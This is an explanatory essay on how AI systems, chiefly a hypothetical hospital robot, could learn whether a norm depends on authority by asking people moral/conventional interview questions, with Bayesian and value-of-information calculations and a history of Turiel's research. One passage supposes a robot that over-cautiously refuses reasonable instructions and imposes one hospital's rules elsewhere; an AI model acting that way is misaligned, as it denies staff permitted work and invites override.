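# Asking people whether a norm depends on authority, as a way for AI systems to learn norms

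## What watching people leaves undecided, and what a question can add

Norm learning is a branch of artificial intelligence research on how a machine can find out what the people around it require, allow and forbid. In many of its methods, the system watches what people do and infers the standards behind it. Developmental psychologists have devised questions to separate rules that hold only because someone says so from standards that people would keep anyway. As well as watching people, a machine could ask these questions of the people it works with.

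Consider a robot that carries medicines and papers around a hospital. Over several months it records that staff never use the north staircase, even when it is the shortest way, and never read a patient's chart aloud in the corridor. Suppose the manager has closed the staircase to staff to keep it clear for visitors, and staff would happily use it if she changed her mind. Reading a chart aloud, however, lets strangers hear about a patient's illness, and staff would object to it even if the manager gave permission. The robot's record doesn't reflect this difference, because it shows only that staff never do either.

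### Norms and habits

A norm is a shared standard by which people judge an act required, allowed or forbidden. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 2019) defines it more precisely as an instruction to perform or not perform an action in a given context, where enough members of the community both follow the instruction and demand that others follow it. The demand separates a norm from a habit, which people can break without anyone objecting. Many people put milk in their coffee, an example from Malle and colleagues, but they don't demand that others do the same. They do expect each other to queue for the coffee. A robot that only watches people can't always detect this difference. If staff avoided the north staircase only because the lift is quicker, the robot's data would look the same as if a norm forbade using the stairs.

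Psychologists also divide norms by purpose into moral norms, which concern harm, justice and rights, and conventional norms, such as dress codes, which help a group coordinate. This division comes mostly from Elliot Turiel, who began interviewing children about rule-breaking in the 1970s. *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains his view that people think moral norms hold everywhere and no institution can cancel them, but accept that conventions vary from place to place and that an authority can change them.

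This is a hypothesis about how people think, and it could fail for a particular norm or community, so it helps to have separate terms for a norm's relation to authority. A norm is authority-contingent if it would stop binding if someone entitled to change it did so, and authority-independent if people think it would bind whatever any authority said. In the hospital as described, the staircase norm is authority-contingent and the chart norm is authority-independent.

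### Why more demonstrations do not help

A demonstration is observed human behaviour from which a system learns. Every demonstration that the robot has collected comes from a period in which the manager's rules were in force. Under those rules a staff member who avoids the staircase because the manager says so behaves like one who would avoid it regardless. Write C for the hypothesis that a norm is authority-contingent and I for the hypothesis that it is authority-independent. If both make each day's behaviour equally probable while the rule stands, then by Bayes' theorem, for demonstrations d₁ to dₙ,

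P(C | d₁ … dₙ) / P(I | d₁ … dₙ) = P(C) / P(I).

The odds between the possible reasons are the same after n demonstrations as before the first one. A thousand more days of watching would make the robot surer that staff avoid the staircase, but no surer why.

The argument depends on the two hypotheses making the same predictions, but in a real hospital their predictions might differ slightly. Staff may use the staircase when the manager is on holiday. Somebody may also break a norm in front of the robot, and bystanders' reactions could then help it tell the hypotheses apart. Yucel, Hepach and Vaish (2020), in *Young Children and Adults Show Differential Arousal to Moral and Conventional Transgressions*, showed videos of norm violations to 3-year-olds, 4-year-olds and undergraduates. In every age group, viewers' pupils dilated differently when somebody destroyed another person's artwork than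 when somebody played a game wrongly. But these reactions occur only after a violation, and the hospital robot has seen none. Malle and colleagues point out that when people comply with a prohibition there is typically no behaviour to observe, and that people voice disapproval less often in communities where compliance is high.

Before seeing any demonstrations, a robot built on a large language model would probably guess that medical confidentiality matters more than the use of a staircase. That guess is part of the prior odds, P(C) / P(I), and the demonstrations neither confirm nor correct it. General knowledge is also little help with a local matter such as one particular staircase.

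Research on inverse reinforcement learning has reached a related conclusion more formally. These methods assume that people act to earn a high reward, a numerical score for each act in each situation, and infer the reward from behaviour. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied people acting under a constraint, which is the nearest formal counterpart to a manager's rule. One of their examples has only two acts. A person values the first at 0 and the second at 2, but the constraint caps the second at 75 per cent of all choices, and the person chooses it exactly that often. Without the cap, the person would choose it 88 per cent of the time, rather than always, because the model makes choices partly random. A learner that ignores the cap can reproduce the behaviour perfectly by assuming that the person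 values the second act at about 1.1 more than the first. When the cap is removed, this learner wrongly predicts that the share will stay at 75 per cent. Knowing that the cap exists is not enough to recover the person's values either, because any gap in value larger than 1.1 produces the same choices while the cap binds.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also proved, under certain technical conditions, that a learned reward carries over to all settings of the constraints and to slightly altered environments only if it matches the true reward up to an added constant. Demonstrations from a single environment are not enough to recover the reward this closely unless the learner can assume in advance that it has a suitably restricted form. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) reports that even unlimited feedback in one environment may not determine the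 reward. In its example of two small grid worlds, a reward taught only in the less informative world can fail in the other.

Demonstrations from as few as two sufficiently different environments can resolve the ambiguity, as Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) note in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their method for choosing those environments suits cases where the environment is easy to alter, such as a robotics laboratory that can vary the friction of an object. But no hospital manager will let staff read charts aloud for a week so that a robot can see whether they do. All this work concerns rewards and physical surroundings, not authority, so it applies to the staircase only by analogy. The simpler argument from Bayes' theorem does not depend on it.

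Watching others is a weak way to learn even what a norm is, which is the easier task. In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) placed AI agents as newcomers in a simulated community with a hidden and deliberately arbitrary norm. For 200 steps the newcomer could watch the others and see a public mark whenever anyone broke the norm. The strongest model tested, Claude Opus 5, afterwards completed its tasks without a violation in 55.3 per cent of episodes. The models' beliefs about the norm improved most after their own violations and hardly at all after they saw others comply. In one run GPT-5.6 Sol kept a false belief despite 173 moves by other agents that contradicted it. When the researchers told this model the norm, its success rate rose from 44.0 to 90.7 per cent. This is decent evidence for having AI systems learn norms from what people tell them. It doesn't bear on the difference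 between the staircase and the chart, since every norm in NormGym was arbitrary.

### When the difference matters

As long as the manager's rules stand and the robot stays in the same hospital, it can avoid both acts and never go wrong. But if the manager reopens the staircase, a robot that took the staircase norm to be authority-independent will keep carrying urgent medicines the long way round. If a manager tells the robot that it may read charts aloud in the corridor to save time, a robot that took the norm against doing so to be authority-contingent will start reading them aloud. The same problem arises if the robot moves to another hospital, even if nobody changes a rule. It has to decide which of its norms to keep following, and the new building may well have a north staircase that everyone uses.

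The mistakes differ in severity. A needless detour wastes a few minutes, but a patient's diagnosis can't be made private again once strangers have overheard it. A robot that treated every regularity as authority-independent, to be safe, would refuse reasonable instructions and apply one hospital's house rules in every other hospital. That would make it less useful and might lead staff to override it even when it was right.

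### Four questions

The robot can ask about the variation it has never seen. The respondent imagines that the rule is gone or the place is different, and reports a judgment. There are four things to ask, and their order matters.

The robot first asks whether the act is all right now. Psychologists start the same way. In *The development and diversity of religious cognition and behavior*, an interview protocol for children, the researcher describes things people did and the child answers "okay" or "not okay", or gives a thumbs up or down. The robot needs this answer first to tell habits from rules. If it started by asking whether staff could use the staircase with the manager's permission, a nurse who avoids the stairs out of laziness and a nurse who is obeying a rule would both say yes.

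If the respondent objects to the act, the robot next asks the authority question, which is whether the act would be all right if the rule were lifted or an authority allowed it. *No Fair!* (Yucel, Brence and Vaish, 2026) asked 4-year-olds a version that began "If your teacher said it was okay to do this", and only about acts that the child had already judged bad. The robot then asks the elsewhere question, which is whether the act would be all right in another place, group or time, and finally asks why.

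Together these questions make up the moral/conventional task, an interview for classifying a judgment as moral or conventional. The answers to the authority and elsewhere questions are called criterion judgments, to distinguish them from the reasons people give. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a judgment counts as moral if the respondent thinks the act is wrong, would be wrong whatever an authority said, and would be wrong elsewhere. It counts as conventional if the respondent thinks the act is wrong but would accept it if an authority allowed it, and would also accept it in another place. Young children can make this distinction in clear cases. According to *How Do Children Socially Learn from Narrative Fiction*, 3-year-olds say hitting is wrong even if a teacher allows it, but children accept calling a teacher by their first name if the teacher agrees.

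For the hospital, the likely answers run as follows.

| Question | North staircase | Chart in the corridor | What the robot learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it all right now? | No | No | Neither regularity is a mere habit |
| Would it be all right if the manager lifted the rule? | Yes | No | The manager can end the staircase norm but not the chart norm |
| Would it be all right in another hospital? | Yes | No | The chart norm should travel with the robot; the staircase norm should not |
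| Why? | The manager wants the stairs clear for visitors | Strangers would hear about the patient's illness | What each norm is for |

A respondent might instead say that the staircase would stay off limits whatever the manager decided, but that staircases in other hospitals are fine, because the steps on this one are cracked. This norm is authority-independent but local, so it fits neither of the two scored patterns. Or a health ministry might have barred staff from emergency stairs in every hospital in the country. Using the stairs would then be wrong in the next hospital too, but the ministry could make it acceptable by lifting the ban. A robot that asked only one of the two questions and guessed the other answer would get both cases wrong.

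In the case of the cracked steps, the robot can also learn from the reason that a repair would end the norm, which no yes-or-no answer about the manager could reveal. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) contrasts its simulated agents, which passively learn existing norms and then comply with them, with people, who can think about what a norm is for and so adapt it to new circumstances. A robot that knows the chart norm protects the patient from being overheard has some basis for lowering its voice at a shared bedside, even if it never asked about that case.

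One difficulty with the authority question is that it has to name an authority. If a nurse says that the manager could not permit reading charts aloud, she may mean that it would be wrong regardless, or that the law forbids it and managers cannot change the law. In the second case, the norm could still be authority-contingent, with a legislature as the authority. To tell these apart, the robot would have to ask whether the act would be all right if no rule or law forbade it. A patient's consent is a further complication. If she tells a doctor that he may discuss her results in the corridor, many people would see nothing wrong, though no manager or legislature has changed anything. Her consent removes the ground for objecting in her case but leaves the norm in place for everyone else.

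### Cost, conflicting answers and the choice of respondent

Asking takes up people's time. Four questions about each of two regularities make eight, and a hospital has far more than two regularities. Answers about one place may also reveal little about the next. When Malle and colleagues asked people what one ought to do in various everyday scenes, 95 per cent of the norms that people named applied to a single scene. In *What am I allowed to do here?* (2020), researchers let Pepper, a humanoid robot, ask at most three questions about permitted acts at each location, because they expected more to annoy people. Three questions took about ten seconds, and the robot never got to ask about some of the acts. The limit was a guess, and the experimenter typed in the answers, so the study did not measure how much questioning busy people would tolerate. A robot therefore has to choose which questions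 to ask. The usual guide is the value of information, which is the expected improvement in a decision from learning an answer, before subtracting the burden of asking.

The answers may also conflict. Two nurses may disagree about the staircase, or one nurse may say no on Monday and yes on Thursday. She might have changed her mind, or she might have taken "would it be all right" to mean "would I get into trouble". If the robot takes every reply at face value, one careless yes about the charts is enough to do harm. If it waits until everybody agrees, it will ask many questions and may wait forever.

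It also matters whose judgment the robot relies on. Malle and colleagues accept that some members of a community are better teachers than others and that some will try to corrupt a learning machine, but they trust the community to make up for the failings of its worst members. That offers little protection to a robot that has asked only one person. Even careful sampling would leave open whether people are right, because the interview only classifies what they think. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that calling a judgment moral in this sense identifies the kind of judgment it is and does not imply that it is true. Everyone on a ward could agree that a practice is fine and be mistaken. The hospital manager can say with authority whether the staircase is open, but patients bear the harm when somebody reads out a chart, and a robot that questions only staff will never hear from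 them.

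## Theory: how much an answer tells the learner, and when it is worth asking

Some norms are harder to guess than the ones about the staircase and the chart. Suppose staff never push trolleys through the room where relatives wait, although it is a short cut between two wards, and then the manager lifts the rule against it. If she only wanted to protect a new carpet, the robot may as well take the short cut. But staff will still object if they think it wrong to wheel equipment past families waiting for news. Before deciding, the robot can ask a nurse the authority question, which here is whether trolleys in that room would be all right if the manager allowed them.

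### From an answer to a probability

Let C again be the hypothesis that the norm is authority-contingent, and I the hypothesis that it is authority-independent. Suppose the robot starts with P(C) = 0.7 and P(I) = 0.3. (All the numbers in this example are illustrative.) Bayes' theorem gives the odds after an answer:

P(C | answer) / P(I | answer) = [P(C) / P(I)] × [P(answer | C) / P(answer | I)].

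The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. It equals 1 for behaviour observed while the rule stood, so more watching left the odds unchanged. The authority question can change the odds because the two hypotheses predict different answers. Suppose a nurse replies "yes, fine if allowed" with probability 0.8 if C is true and 0.1 if I is true. These probabilities are not 1 and 0 because people mishear, misread the question or hold views their colleagues don't share.

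A "yes" multiplies the odds of C by 8, from 7:3 (about 2.3) to about 18.7, which raises the probability of C to 0.95. A "no" multiplies the odds by 0.2/0.9, which lowers the probability to 0.34. The robot would then still see about a one-in-three chance that the norm rests only on the manager's authority.

### What one answer is worth

Suppose that, now the rule is gone, taking the short cut is worth 1 if C is true and −10 if I is true, since distressing a family is much worse than a detour. Refraining is worth 0 either way. If the robot doesn't ask, it refrains, because the short cut's expected value is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 10 = −2.3. If it asks, it can take the short cut after a "yes" and refrain after a "no".

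| Case | Probability | Result | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| C is true, nurse says yes | 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 | +1 | +0.56 |
| I is true, nurse says yes | 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 | −10 | −0.30 |
| Nurse says no | 0.41 | 0 | 0 |

The total is 0.26 with asking and 0 without, so the value of information is 0.26. If the nurse never made mistakes, it would be 0.7. Mistaken refusals account for 0.14 of the 0.44 difference and mistaken permissions for 0.30, although mistaken permissions are much rarer.

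The same calculation works for any question. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, set it out for agents built on language models. Write V(b) for the expected result of the best available act under belief b. The value of a question is then

VoI = Σ P(answer) × V(belief after that answer) − V(present belief),

and the agent asks only if this exceeds the cost of asking. Before costs, the value can't be negative, since the agent is free to ignore the reply. That guarantee holds only if the agent is right about how people err. If nurses who hold the norm to be authority-independent actually said "yes" 30 per cent of the time, a robot that trusted the figure of 10 per cent would lose 0.34 on average by following its plan.

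The figure of 0.26 also applies only to a single journey made after the manager has lifted the rule. While the rule stands, the robot stays out of the room whatever the nurse says. Asking in advance about one future journey is therefore worth 0.26 times the probability that the rule will have been lifted by then, or 0.026 if that probability is one in ten. But if the robot makes the journey every day and nothing else would correct it, the same answer guides every trip, and its value adds up across them.

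### A second nurse

After a "yes", the robot could ask a second nurse and go through only if both say "yes". If the nurses' errors are independent, this plan is worth 0.7 × 0.8² × 1 − 0.3 × 0.1² × 10 = 0.448 − 0.03 = 0.418. The robot now passes up more harmless short cuts, but its expected loss from harmful ones falls to a tenth. After a "no", asking one more nurse is useless, because a "yes" and a "no" together multiply the odds by only 1.8, and the robot would still refrain.

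The improvement comes entirely from the nurses making their errors independently. If both make the same mistakes because they misread the question in the same way, the second reply always repeats the first, and the plan is worth 0.26, as it was with one nurse. If the second nurse repeats the first nurse's answer half the time and otherwise answers independently, the plan is worth 0.339. A robot should therefore prefer a second respondent who is unlikely to share the first one's mistakes, and finding such people takes knowledge of the community that the formula doesn't supply.

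### When a question is worthless

The short cut is better than refraining only if the odds of C over I are higher than the loss divided by the gain, here 10. The odds start at 7/3. To lift them past 10, a "yes" must be more than 10 ÷ (7/3), or about 4.3, times as likely under C as under I. With G for the gain and L for the loss, the condition for any robot that would otherwise refrain is

P(yes | C) / P(yes | I) > P(I) × L / (P(C) × G).

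In the example the ratio is 8, so the question is useful. If it were 4, the robot would refrain whether the answer was "yes" or "no", and the question would be useless even if asking took no time or effort. The threshold rises in proportion to the possible loss.

| Loss if I is true | How many times as likely "yes" must be under C | Value of asking one nurse | Value of asking a second after a "yes", with independent errors |
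|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.1 | 0.41 | 0.433 |
| 10 | 4.3 | 0.26 | 0.418 |
| 20 | 8.6 | 0 | 0.388 |
| 50 | 21.4 | 0 | 0.298 |
| 100 | 42.9 | 0 | 0.148 |

Once the loss is above about 18.7, no single nurse's permission is enough. Two independent permissions have a combined ratio of 64 and are enough for a loss of up to about 149. But if the second nurse just repeats the first nurse's answer half the time, the combined ratio drops to 13, and two permissions no longer justify risking a loss of even 50. This is a problem for cases like the patient's chart, where a robot most needs to be right.

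If the loss is below about 2.3, the robot would take the short cut if it didn't ask, so only a "no" could change its plan. A "no" leaves odds of 0.52, so if the loss is smaller than that, the robot would take the short cut whatever the nurse said. A single answer is therefore worth something only when the loss is between about half the gain and 19 times the gain. It is worth most, 0.49, when the loss is about 2.3 times the gain.

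In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) draw two lessons for language-model assistants, and both fit this pattern. One is that an assistant shouldn't use the common method of choosing questions by how much they reduce its uncertainty. The nurse's answer gives about 0.33 bits about C and I in every row of the table, including the rows where it is worth nothing to a robot that can ask only once.

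The other concerns correction. Asking first often brings no benefit when users can easily correct a mistake right after the assistant has acted. If relatives would just wave the robot away and forget about it, the loss might be small enough for the robot to go in without asking. But this depends on people speaking up, which families waiting for bad news may not do, and it doesn't work for harms that an apology can't undo.

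### Looking more than one question ahead

A robot that values each question as if it were the last can miss a series of questions worth asking. Suppose nurses who hold the norm to be authority-independent say "yes" 20 per cent of the time instead of 10. The ratio falls to 4, below the threshold of 4.3, so one question alone is worth nothing and this robot would not ask it. But two independent "yes" answers have a ratio of 16, and the plan of asking a second nurse after a "yes" is worth 0.448 − 0.12 = 0.328.

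Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, found the same trap in a more general problem. Their agent acts repeatedly but sees the reward for an act only if it asks, and each query carries a fixed penalty. It should ask whenever the expected value of the observation exceeds the penalty. One more observation usually doesn't change which option looks best, so a greedy agent values it at or near zero and stops asking too early. Calculating the long-run value exactly is impractical except in tiny problems, so they compared rules of thumb instead. No rule was best in every case, and in one simulated environment with a high penalty, never asking did remarkably well.

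Two of their observations apply directly to norms. In the simplest version of the problem, where the agent repeatedly chooses among the same options, the best strategy is to query for a time and then stop for good, because the agent has less and less time left to use what it learns. The robot's questions are likewise most useful when it is new to the hospital. The agent should also not query about situations that it can't avoid. Every chess game begins from the same position, so learning that position's reward could not improve a player's choices. If the robot had to go to the pharmacy and the only way there ran through the relatives' room, the nurse's opinion would not change its route.

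The agent in this work can observe only the reward of what it is doing. To learn whether anyone minds the trolley, it would have to push the trolley through. The authority question avoids the need to act because it is about something nobody has done. Schulze and Evans (2018), in *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, related the same problem to Bayes-adaptive decision processes, in which the agent's beliefs are part of the situation it plans from. Such a plan can include asking the second nurse before the first has replied.

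### Choosing questions without a prior

The calculations so far assume a prior of 0.3 for I, but the robot may have no good basis for that number. With a loss of 10, one question is useful if the prior is between about 0.02 and 0.44, so a rough guess is often enough, though not always.

*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2009) presents a method that needs no prior. The learner knows only a lower and an upper bound on the reward of each act in each situation. For any given rewards, the regret of a policy (a rule for what to do in every situation) is how far it falls short of the best policy. The learner finds each policy's largest regret over all rewards within the bounds and adopts the policy for which this is smallest, a criterion called minimax regret. To improve on that policy, the learner asks the user whether one reward is at least the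 midpoint of its bounds, and either answer halves the interval.

The learner chooses what to ask about with a rule that Regan and Boutilier call "current solution". For each act in each situation, it multiplies the width of the reward interval by how often the adopted policy performs that act there. It does the same for the rival policy that could beat the adopted one by the most, then asks about the largest product. The reward for an act that neither policy performs can stay uncertain. In 20 random problems with 50 unknown rewards each, the learner reached a provably best policy after fewer than 100 questions on average, though the intervals still had 68 per cent of their original total width. A learner that always asked about the widest interval cut the total width to 16 per cent of the original but reduced its regret more slowly.

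In the trolley example, refraining has a maximum regret of 1 (the missed gain if C is true) and going through has a maximum regret of 10, so the robot refrains. A reply certain to be correct would reduce the maximum regret to 0, but a fallible "yes" rules out neither hypothesis. Regan and Boutilier treat every answer as true and leave mistaken answers to future work.

If the robot knows how often people err, it can still avoid using a prior by comparing whole plans. The expected regret of each plan is as follows.

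| Plan | Regret if C is true | Regret if I is true | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never go through | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Always go through | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Go through after one "yes" | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| Go through after two independent "yes" answers | 0.36 | 0.1 | 0.36 |

By this standard, asking one nurse is no better than never going through, but asking two is much better. The drawback of dropping the prior is that the robot becomes more cautious, because it guards equally against both hypotheses even if it has good reason to think one of them is far-fetched.

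### Asking which side effects people mind

In this tradition, the work closest to norm learning comes from research on negative side effects, the unwanted changes a machine makes while pursuing its goal. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) describes a simulated robot that has to turn off a switch across a room with a carpet, boxes and doors. The robot knows that it may change some features of the room and must leave others alone. It doesn't know whether it may change the rest, and it treats changing them as forbidden until the user says otherwise.

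The robot first works out which unknown features matter. It finds the best route for different combinations of permissions the user might give, and keeps only the features that at least one of these routes would change. In the example, it never asks about the third box or the third door, because none of these routes would change them.

The robot may ask about a fixed number, k, of the remaining features in a single query. For each possible set of k features, it calculates how much better another set of k could have done in the worst case, across everything the user might permit. It asks about the set for which this worst-case shortfall is smallest. In simulations on a small grid with carpets, this method's advantage over a greedy one was largest when the robot could ask about only four of ten relevant carpets.

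That method improves on a safe route the robot already knows. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) addresses the case where the robot has no such route. It uses the prior again, and the aim is to ask the fewest questions, on average, needed to find a safe route or prove that none exists. To adapt one of its examples to the hospital, suppose two routes to the pharmacy both cross the relatives' room, and then one goes through a kitchen and the other through a store. The room is permitted with probability 0.5, and the kitchen and store with probability 0.6 each. A robot that asks about the room first needs 1.7 questions on average, because a "no" immediately rules out both routes. One that starts with the kitchen, because a "yes" is likelier there, needs 2.24.

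These robots ask whether the user minds a change now, not whether an authority could make it acceptable. A feature the user has forbidden stays forbidden, and the robot cannot represent that the manager could later permit something she now forbids. Zhang and colleagues also assume that users answer correctly and that permission for one thing reveals nothing about another. Their method of narrowing down which features to ask about would still save a norm learner many questions. The learner need not ask about the staircase if taking it would not make any errand quicker, even if it is unsure why staff avoid the stairs.

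### Programs that weigh an answer against its cost

In 2026, Dong and colleagues applied value of information to assistants built on language models. Their program has a language model estimate what the user wants and how the user would reply to a question, then asks the question only if its value exceeds a set threshold. They tested it on a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

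In a test that combined the guessing game with diagnosis, the program that calculated the value of each question had its largest lead over the best alternative, 1.36 points, when each question deducted 0.05 points from the score. But when the deduction was 0.10, it scored 1.38 and the best alternative scored 2.28. At 0.20 it scored −0.96, while a program that never asked scored 0, because it kept asking questions when the deduction was too large to justify them. Dong and colleagues also found the models' probabilities less reliable for diagnosis than for guessing animals, and a program with unreliable probabilities can easily overestimate how much an answer will help.

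In a test on planning household tasks, the program of Nguyen-Hien and colleagues satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of users' preferences. A model trained specifically to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44 per cent and asked roughly five times as many questions. The program also did about 6 percentage points better than one that always asked. However, language models played the users in these tests, so the results are good evidence that the calculation saves questions with simulated users, but weak evidence that it would with busy nurses. The tests also concerned what one user wants, and the programs never had to find out whether a norm depends on authority.

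### What a question costs

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one person who is available only from time to time. The model assigns a separate penalty to each period that a task remains unfinished, each search for the missing information elsewhere, each interruption and each answer. An agent that finds the answer itself can withdraw its question, which spares the person from answering but not from being interrupted.

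Treating these costs separately changes when it is worth asking. An agent with other work to do can be better off asking early, since the reply may arrive while it works. When several agents are waiting, no method of scoring each agent separately gives the best order for the person to answer in, because every question delays the others. In simulations, a policy that accounted for how pairs of tasks delay each other had total costs 18 to 31 per cent lower on average than three standard rules. Searching has a particular weakness for learning norms, because the hospital's rule book would show the robot what the manager has forbidden, but probably not what staff would object to if she hadn't forbidden it.

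Delay can also make the answer less useful. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave agents missing information at different points in their work. On one set of tasks where the goal was missing, agents had a 78 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts if they learned it 10 per cent of the way through, 50 per cent if they learned it 30 per cent of the way through, and 40 per cent if they never learned it. Information about rules and limits, which are more like norms, kept more of its value when it came late. On a set of programming tasks, the success rate was 81 per cent with early information, 68 per cent with very late information and 56 per cent with none. These agents could redo some of their work, but a robot that asks about the relatives' room after going through it can only do better next time.

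The burden of an interruption depends on whom it interrupts. *LHAW (2026)* reports an experiment that varied how valuable an agent was told its user's time was. The agent gained more from each question when it was told that the time was more valuable. When it had a supervisor to consult, it completed more of its work but gained less per question.

Fatigue is different because it makes answers less reliable as well as using up time. Wang and colleagues leave it out by assuming that every answer is correct. Dong and colleagues give a tenth question the same penalty as the first, which they acknowledge is a simplification. Suppose a tired nurse answers "yes" or "no" at random, with equal probability, one time in ten, and otherwise answers as before. The value of asking her about the trolleys then falls from 0.26 to 0.12, and it reaches zero once she answers at random about 18 per cent of the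 time. How quickly people reach that point has to be measured, but the robot should count the damage to later answers against each question. If it has ten trivial questions and one about the relatives' room, it should ask the one about the room first.

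## Interview experiments: where the questions come from and what they found

The calculations about the relatives' room assume that a nurse says "yes, fine if allowed" with probability 0.8 if the norm is authority-contingent and 0.1 if it is authority-independent. To measure these probabilities, a researcher has to ask people about norms whose status is already fairly clear and count the answers. Developmental psychologists have done this since the 1970s, mostly with children, to settle a dispute about how children think.

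### Turiel's dispute with Piaget and Kohlberg

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget interviewed children about the rules of their games for a book published in 1932. *Children's Understanding of Social Rules and Social Status* (Nobes and Pawson, 2003) recounts that young children told him adults or God had invented the rules and that it would be wrong to change them. Piaget concluded that young children take every rule to be sacred and unalterable, and begin to see game rules as conventions only at about 12. Lawrence Kohlberg, an American psychologist influenced by Piaget, held that children between about two and a half and six call an act wrong because people get punished for it. If either was right, a four-year-old would give the same answer about hitting as about talking in class, so there would be little point in asking her the authority question.

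Turiel, a former student of Kohlberg's, thought that children reason about morals and conventions separately from an early age. To test which kind of judgment a child was making, he drew on philosophers who had been trying since the 1950s to define morality. R. M. Hare had proposed that moral rules are universalizable, meaning that they contain no names or descriptions of particular individuals. Turiel turned this into the elsewhere question. A child who thinks it morally wrong to push someone at her school should also think it wrong in another town, or last year. The authority question comes from the idea that moral obligations are categorical. Turiel quoted Alan Gewirth, who held that nobody can escape a moral obligation by citing their own wishes or an institution's practices. Turiel's account of conventions as local and open to change owed most to John Searle, a philosopher at his university.

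According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosophers never agreed on any of these features. Some denied that moral judgments must be universalizable. Others proposed different marks of a moral principle, for example that it overrides all other principles or that people feel guilty when they break it. Turiel chose some of the disputed features without resolving the dispute. This mattered little for his purpose, because if young children answered the questions differently for hitting than for wearing pyjamas to school, then they did not treat all rules alike, whatever the correct definition of morality.

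### One interview from start to finish

Suppose a researcher tells a child a short story, or vignette, in which a girl pushes a schoolmate off a swing. The researcher asks whether that was all right, and the child says no. The researcher then asks the authority question, which is whether it would still be wrong if the principal said there was no rule against pushing people off swings. The researcher also asks whether it would be wrong at a school in another town or country, and finally why it is wrong.

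If the child calls pushing wrong every time, the researcher classifies her judgment as moral. If she would accept pushing both with the principal's permission and at another school, the researcher classifies her judgment as conventional. Researchers base the classification only on these answers and code children's reasons separately, to see whether children with moral judgments talk about harm, justice or rights, and whether children with conventional judgments talk about rules, custom or punishment.

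Real interviews are often shorter. MoralEdK12's *Social Domain Theory*, a web page by Turiel's collaborator Larry Nucci, reproduces one with a four-year-old girl who had just seen two incidents at her preschool. In one, a boy had hit another too hard. She said there was a rule against hitting hard, and that it would not be all right even without the rule, "because he could get hurt and start to cry". In the other, some children had been noisy. She said there was a rule about being quiet, and that without it noise would be all right, "because there is no rule". The interviewer asked her to suppose there was no rule, but did not mention a teacher or any other authority, or ask about other places.

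### What children answered

The interview with the girl follows the method in Nucci and Turiel's *Social Interactions and the Development of Social Concepts in Preschool Children* (1978). They observed children in ten preschools and interviewed some who had seen another child misbehave. The children's view of an event as moral or conventional agreed with the researchers' classification in 83 per cent of cases.

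*Social Interactions and the Development of Social Concepts in Pre-School Children* (Nucci and Turiel, 1976), their preliminary report, describes interviews with children aged 3 to 5. One researcher recorded an event while another questioned a child who had watched it. The researchers counted the child's answer as moral if she said the act was wrong whether or not there was a rule, and as conventional if she said it was wrong only because of a rule. A judge who did not know the hypothesis then read descriptions of the events and scored each one as moral if somebody suffered an injustice, such as an injury, a loss or a broken promise, and as conventional if it disturbed the order of the school. In the early data, from four preschools, the judge and the child agreed on 43 of 46 events.

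We can use the later figure of 83 per cent in the robot's calculation if we assume that children's answers departed from the researchers' classification equally often for both kinds of event. Children were then 0.83/0.17, or about 4.9, times as likely to say "all right without the rule" about a conventional event as about a moral one. In the trolley example, where the possible loss is ten times the gain, an answer is useful only if this ratio is at least 4.3. On this estimate, one preschooler's answer would narrowly meet that threshold.

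In the preliminary report, adults responded with almost the same intensity to both kinds of misbehaviour, averaging 1.45 for conventional events and 1.42 for moral ones. A robot that measured how sternly teachers reacted would have learned nothing about which norms depend on a rule. It would have learned more by noting who reacted. Children, nearly always the victims, responded to more than four in five moral events, whereas only an adult responded to 46 of the 50 conventional ones.

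Over the following decade researchers repeated the interview many times, usually with vignettes instead of real incidents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the results as overwhelmingly in Turiel's favour. By age four, and often earlier, most children gave systematically different answers about the two kinds of act. Judith Smetana's 1981 study found this pattern, as did studies of adults, children with autism, and people of several nationalities and religions. According to *How Do Children Socially Learn from Narrative Fiction*, more than 100 studies support some capacity for moral judgment in preschoolers. On average, though, the difference between children's answers about the two kinds of act is moderate, and it grows with age.

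Nearly all this evidence concerns a narrow set of acts. The moral transgressions were typically unprovoked hitting, stealing and destroying someone's property, and the conventional ones were chewing gum in class, talking without raising a hand and calling a teacher by her first name. Critics of the tradition call the moral ones "schoolyard" transgressions. James Blair used such acts even when his respondents included imprisoned psychopathic murderers.

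### Four-year-olds who rejected the teacher's permission

In their 2026 study of fairness, Yucel and colleagues asked 30 four-year-olds in the United States the authority question and got nearly the same answer about every kind of act. The children watched 16 videos during a video call. Four showed moral violations, such as hitting or tearing up another child's picture, and four showed conventional ones, such as wearing pyjamas to school. In another four, one child took more of something than another. The last four showed harmless acts. Each child rated all 16 acts on a scale from "very, very bad" to "very, very nice" before hearing the authority question.

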